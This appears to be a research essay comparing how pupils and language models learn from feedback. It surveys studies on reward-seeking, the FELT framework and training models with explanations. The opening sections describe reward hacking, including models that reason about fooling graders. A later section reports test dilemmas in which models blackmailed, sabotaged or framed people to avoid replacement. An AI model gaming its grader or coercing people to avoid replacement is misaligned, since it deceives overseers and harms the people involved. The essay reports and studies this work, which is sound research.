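But doing what the developers want also works in many environments, so variety in training favors it over narrow tricks just as much as it favors reward-seeking. Reward-seeking has an advantage only where it scores better, for instance because some tests reward exploits that the developers would reject. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is one of several motives that would score about equally well, and suggests that inoculation prompting could help well-meant motives score as well. If the prompt permits an exploit, a model that does as it is asked can earn that reward too.

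### Is this interpretation?

When people trained Fido, the reward maximisers that got stuck in loops added up numbers without any information about who gave them or why. The late version of o3 had such information, and it changed its behaviour when documents attributed different preferences to the grader. In that limited sense, it interpreted its reward. Interpreting reward in this sense doesn't require any experience of wanting approval, or even a stable goal. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the score-chasing of current models as still "somewhat incoherent".

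Some evidence also comes from inside the models. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 represents easily exploited environments differently from those that are hard to exploit, and that this difference grew during training. Weakening the model's representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward, so the information about the grader was helping to produce the behaviour.

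Written reasoning is harder to interpret. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes a finding that models gave an explicit rationale in 72% of reward-hacking episodes. The researcher took this as a sign that models often treat exploits as legitimate problem-solving. If so, some models may be drawing the first lesson wrongly, by mistaking the exploit for what the developers wanted. But a rationale can also be an excuse, and the same survey describes models that reason openly about fooling the grader.

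None of these studies tested whether a model learns different things from the same human rating depending on what the rater meant. Højmark and colleagues' method could be adapted to test this. Before training, one copy of a model would read documents saying that its raters click thumbs-up only for correct work, and another would read that they often click it as encouragement. Both would then train on identical clicks. If the second copy became less confident than the first in the answers that earned a thumbs-up, that would show that the described purpose of a rating changed what the model learned from it.

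## Whether the classroom findings carry over to machine learners

Research on pupils suggests an argument about AI systems that learn from ratings:

1. Feedback that contains more information helps pupils more.
2. The information is what helps them.
3. Machine learners can use the same information.
4. So developers should add richer feedback to ratings, or read more into the ratings they already have.

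Fuller feedback generally helps pupils more. In the reanalysis by Wisniewski and colleagues, high-information feedback had about twice the average effect of correction and four times that of reward or punishment. There are exceptions, such as the readers who did better with the correct answer alone than with explanations of the wrong answers.

It is harder to show that the information itself produces the effect. Fuller comments also take longer to read, and a teacher who writes them may teach more carefully in other ways. In the experiments by Yeager and colleagues, a note about high expectations more than doubled the corrections pupils made to an essay, although the note contained no information about the essay.

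*Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) gets closer to an answer. People write equations to describe a scenario. One group sees whether the equation was right, along with the correct one. A second group also sees a labelled diagram and an explanation that is the same for everyone, and a third gets a personalised explanation. Differences between these groups can't come from different subjects or tests, as they can when researchers compare separate studies, but they could still come from the diagram or the extra reading time.

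### FELT, a framework borrowed from education

Whether a machine can use the same information depends partly on what kind it is. In *Let Me Teach You*, Borges, Tandon and colleagues (2023) sorted the kinds by adapting educational models of feedback to language models. They complained that AI researchers relied on "intuitive guesses" about what makes feedback useful, and started instead from a review of 15 educational models. They call the result FELT, after its four parts: feedback, errors, learner and task.

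The task part covers how hard the work is, what instructions come with it, and whether it has a single right answer. The learner part covers what the model already knows and how feedback reaches it, for example through reinforcement learning or as text in a prompt. The errors part distinguishes cases such as a lucky guess and a systematic mistake in reasoning, which call for different responses. Feedback varies in content, source and timing.

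Borges and colleagues divide the content into four types, which can be illustrated with the tenant's half-right letter:

| Type | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Learner status | What the learner got right or wrong | "The tone is good but the sum is wrong." |
| Goal | The correct answer or an example solution | "The sum should be 850." |
| Procedural | Instructions for another attempt | "Subtract the agreed deductions first." |
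| Peripheral | Background or a clearer account of the task | "A deduction is money the landlord may keep." |

Learner status corresponds to evaluation, and procedural content corresponds to guidance. The other two types can also guide a learner, but the learner has to work out what to do. A thumbs-up contains only a little information about learner status and nothing from the other types.

Feedback with the same content can also vary along ten dimensions, such as whether it addresses a whole answer or a single word, and whether it tells the learner something new. Borges and colleagues think AI researchers have ignored such distinctions. They cite work that treats "write a step-by-step reasoning trace before the solution" as the same kind of feedback as a request for something relevant and easy to check, although the first is an instruction and the second only clarifies the task.

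Of the earlier studies they list, thirteen used learner-status feedback, eight procedural, four peripheral and three goal, with some studies counted more than once. Like the teachers recorded in Queensland, AI researchers had most often used feedback about how the learner was doing.

FELT leaves out the learner's emotions, motivation, sense of control and willingness to accept feedback, because Borges and colleagues don't think these apply to current language models. Feedback in FELT can therefore have only two purposes, to improve performance or to clarify the task. This excludes encouragement and a rater's forecast of how the learner will do. The exclusion is reasonable when writing feedback for a model, which may have no morale to keep up, but it is a serious gap when interpreting feedback from people, who may encourage a model whether or not encouragement helps.

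Procedural feedback in FELT can include general advice on how to solve problems and monitor one's own work. But the framework's account of the learner leaves out the higher levels at which a pupil might process feedback, because language models didn't seem capable of them. That judgement is out of date, since models that check and revise their reasoning are now common.

Borges and colleagues describe FELT as "only theoretically grounded", and nobody seems to have tested the whole framework since. They suggest that any parts that fail a test may show where language models learn differently from people. One untested idea is to have the model look for mistakes in its own answer before the developer gives it the verdict. The model could then learn from the verdict about both its answer and its assessment of that answer.

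### What models do with more information

*Critique-GRPO* (2025) tests the effect of feedback's content with three kinds of criticism that a study of classroom software might also use: a statement that the solution is wrong, the same statement with the correct answer, and a step-by-step assessment of the solution.

*Feedback Friction* (2025) uses a similar scale, but its feedback never reveals the answer, so the model can't copy it. The simplest feedback is "The answer is wrong!" In a richer version, the model sees the correct solution and writes feedback on its own mistake. In the richest, a stronger model writes the feedback. Even with nearly ideal feedback, the models stopped improving before they reached the accuracy it should have made possible, so models, like pupils, evidently can fail to use good advice.

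Good advice can also be hard to tell from bad. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) compared hints given to small language models and found that those that led to correct answers covered much the same topics as those that didn't. "Basketball player" was among the most common key phrases in both groups. The comparison is crude, because a hint that gave the right number of points scored would have the same key phrases as one that gave the wrong number. Still, it suggests that developers can't identify useful hints by topic or wording alone.

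*No Need for Explanations* (2025) challenges the argument, contending that language models can learn from mistakes in a prompt without any explanation of them. If so, a model may sometimes be able to infer why an answer is wrong, and an explanation would add little.

Models can also make up for uninformative feedback with practice. Suppose one line of a 64-line program is faulty. A comment that names the line locates the fault at once. Yes-or-no feedback takes six answers even if each one rules out half of the remaining lines, since 2⁶ = 64, and a learner who guesses haphazardly needs far more. A pupil would lose patience, but a model may make thousands of attempts during training. This may be partly why models learned faster from scores alone than from hints alone in OpenClaw-RL, although the two together worked best.

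So machine learners can use richer information, but they don't use all of it and sometimes don't need it.

### Where the comparison with pupils breaks down

Pupils can ignore feedback. In *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It* (2025), people training as tutors answered questions about teaching scenarios, and some could ask for comments from a language model. A comment might advise a trainee not to mention the student's mistake explicitly, and to say "Let's take a closer look together at the first step" instead. The trainee could then try again, up to three times. According to the paper, the comments helped people who chose to use them. This choice makes the benefit harder to measure, because people who ask for comments may already be keener to learn.

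A model cannot reject a weight update, the change that training makes to the numbers inside it. This could make rich feedback work better for models than for pupils. If many of the bad results in classrooms come from feedback that draws attention to the self, as Kluger and DeNisi argue, a model without self-esteem to protect would avoid them. But training on a wrong correction will still change the model, whereas a pupil can refuse to believe it. A model that reads feedback in a prompt is more like a pupil, as the results on feedback friction suggest.

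A pupil can discount praise that is meant as encouragement. Suppose a teacher praises 80% of a struggling pupil's bad drawings, to keep the pupil going, but only 50% of the good ones. If half the drawings are good, a pupil who knows about this habit can work out that a praised drawing is only 38% likely to be good. A model trained to maximise praise would learn to draw badly, because the teacher praises bad drawings more often.

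The most important difference for this argument is that the classroom effect sizes measure how much pupils learned, not what the teacher meant or whether the pupils understood that meaning. A comment such as "Add a paragraph on the Treaty of Versailles" can improve an essay even if the teacher wrote it out of irritation. Research on how pupils interpret praise, and on notes about high expectations, does deal with meaning, but the large average effects that make the argument attractive don't come from those experiments.

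The classroom averages therefore give some support to adding richer feedback, but almost none to reading more into existing ratings, because the pupils who learned more had received more information, rather than training in how to interpret the same tick as everyone else. A learner can combine a click with what it knows about the rater, but it still can't work out the date of a treaty from a thumbs-up. The case for interpreting ratings has to rest on other evidence, such as the experiments in which people trained virtual dogs.

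### Prior knowledge

The comparison works better in other respects. Education researchers have long argued that the best feedback depends on what the learner already knows, and FELT treats a model's size and earlier training as its prior knowledge.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that smaller models gained far more from feedback. Across 2,000 answers with inserted mistakes, feedback raised the small model's success rate by 35.2 percentage points, from 42.7% to 77.9%, and the large model's by 9.3 points, from 86.3% to 95.6%.

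But the large model had far fewer problems left to solve. Its gain equaled 68% of the problems it had failed to solve alone, compared with 61% for the small model. With feedback from real conversations, the figures were 63% and 36%. The large model's remaining problems were probably also harder. On this measure, the model that solved more problems alone made better use of the feedback. That resembles Kluger and DeNisi's remark that the people who most need feedback may gain the least from it.

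### Teaching Claude why

Teachers often give reasons as well as answers, and Anthropic has tested whether reasons help a model. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In these tests, a model working on its own could reach its goal or avoid replacement by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

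They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant didn't misbehave. For a second version, they generated the assistant's answers with extra instructions, such as to be open and to leave final decisions to people, then removed the instructions before training. These answers were more likely to discuss ethics and values. In a third dataset, a user, rather than the assistant, faced the dilemma, and the assistant gave advice in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

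| Training data | Size (tokens) | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with reasons | About 29 million | 3% |
| The same kind, but more of it | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that resembled the test. It also did better on a separate automated audit for many kinds of bad behaviour. Training on cases like the test had improved the test result without reducing misbehaviour in other audits, so it risked hiding the problem.

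The drop from 15% to 3% is the closest thing to a comparison between answers and explanations. Kutasov and colleagues repeated some of the measurements with 8,000 examples in each set and got similar results, so the number of examples doesn't explain the drop. But the two sets differed in more than their reasons. In one published example with the extra instructions, the assistant also plans to document the problem, state its disagreement and go through the proper channels. The model may have learned from those better actions as well as from the reasons for them.

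The advice format is also not enough on its own. As a final step in preparing that data, Claude rewrote every answer to fit the constitution. Without the rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, barely below where it started. The quality of the answers evidently mattered a great deal, and it is hard to separate from good reasons here.

In a side result that directly concerns human feedback, they chose training examples by the score from the reward model that Anthropic used in RLHF, and the results were even worse than 15%. They suspect this reward model was bad at evaluating such situations. The model they trained seems to have learned something from richer examples that it didn't learn from the scores.

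They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI systems, with explanations of the characters' decisions. Together, the documents and stories cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The models learned the constitution better from documents than from the same material rewritten as questions and answers.

The nearest classroom equivalent to this is a worked example with a commentary. It wasn't feedback in the usual sense, because nobody commented on the model's own attempts. The results are fairly good evidence that reasons can help a model generalise, but they don't show that a reason attached to a rating would do the same.

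### Does the lesson travel?

Other work at Anthropic seems to offer less hope. Lindsey (2026) wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

This is consistent with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, whose own training on test-like dilemmas is a good example of the problem. Their main counterexample is the advice data. However, they used the dilemmas to choose among many versions of their data, so the winning version's score probably overstates how well it would do on new dilemmas. The separate audit is better evidence, though it too covers a limited range of situations. They also say their methods can't replace good reinforcement learning, and they don't claim the methods would stop a model from learning to exploit badly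 designed rewards.

Giving reasons does not guarantee success. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes training a model on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behaved well, including why each system had avoided the bad alternative. Another copy was trained on documents about systems that behaved badly, and a third on neither set. All three were then trained to reason about mathematics and code.

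The documents had the expected effect on multiple-choice questions about similar stories. In more realistic conversations, the two copies given documents mostly did about equally well, and on tests where the model acted as an agent, all three copies had similar averages. The copy given documents about good behaviour did better on a blackmail test, which agrees with Anthropic's result. But the copy given documents about bad behaviour did better on a broad test of concern for people's well-being.

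The two companies' experiments differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. Anthropic's documents described the character it wanted Claude to have, while OpenAI's were about AI systems in general. Anthropic also found that its documents worked well when combined with safety training, which OpenAI left out. Perhaps reasons help most when later training gives the model practice in acting on them.

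Some training methods have succeeded without any special emphasis on reasons. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods to reduce ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Existing benchmarks already measured these problems well, but there is often no good measure of what a rater wants.

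### A direct test

Researchers could test the comparison by giving people and language models the same problems and feedback. *Turning Errors into Successes* already covers most of the human half of this experiment. Each learner would randomly receive one of four kinds of feedback: a verdict, the correct answer, the correct answer with an explanation, or the correct answer with an equally long explanation of a different problem. If the irrelevant explanation helped people as much as the relevant one, the benefit would come from extra time or attention rather than information.

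All the learners would then solve new problems without feedback. Some copies of the model would keep the earlier feedback in the conversation, much as a pupil remembers it. Others would be trained on the feedback and then start a new conversation without it. Comparing these copies would separate the effect of using feedback in the conversation from the effect of learning it through training.

The human half would have to be large, because the difference it needs to detect is probably small. In one review of computer-based feedback, the average effect size was only 0.17 higher for explanations than for correct answers. A study would need about 540 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. That may be why the results of small classroom experiments on explanations so often conflict.

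To test whether learners should infer more from a rating, researchers would need another comparison that keeps the feedback the same and changes only its meaning. Every learner would get identical praise, but half would first find out that the teacher praises everybody. People in that half should rely on the praise less when they judge their own work. The researchers could check whether a model trained on the same praise also relies on it less.
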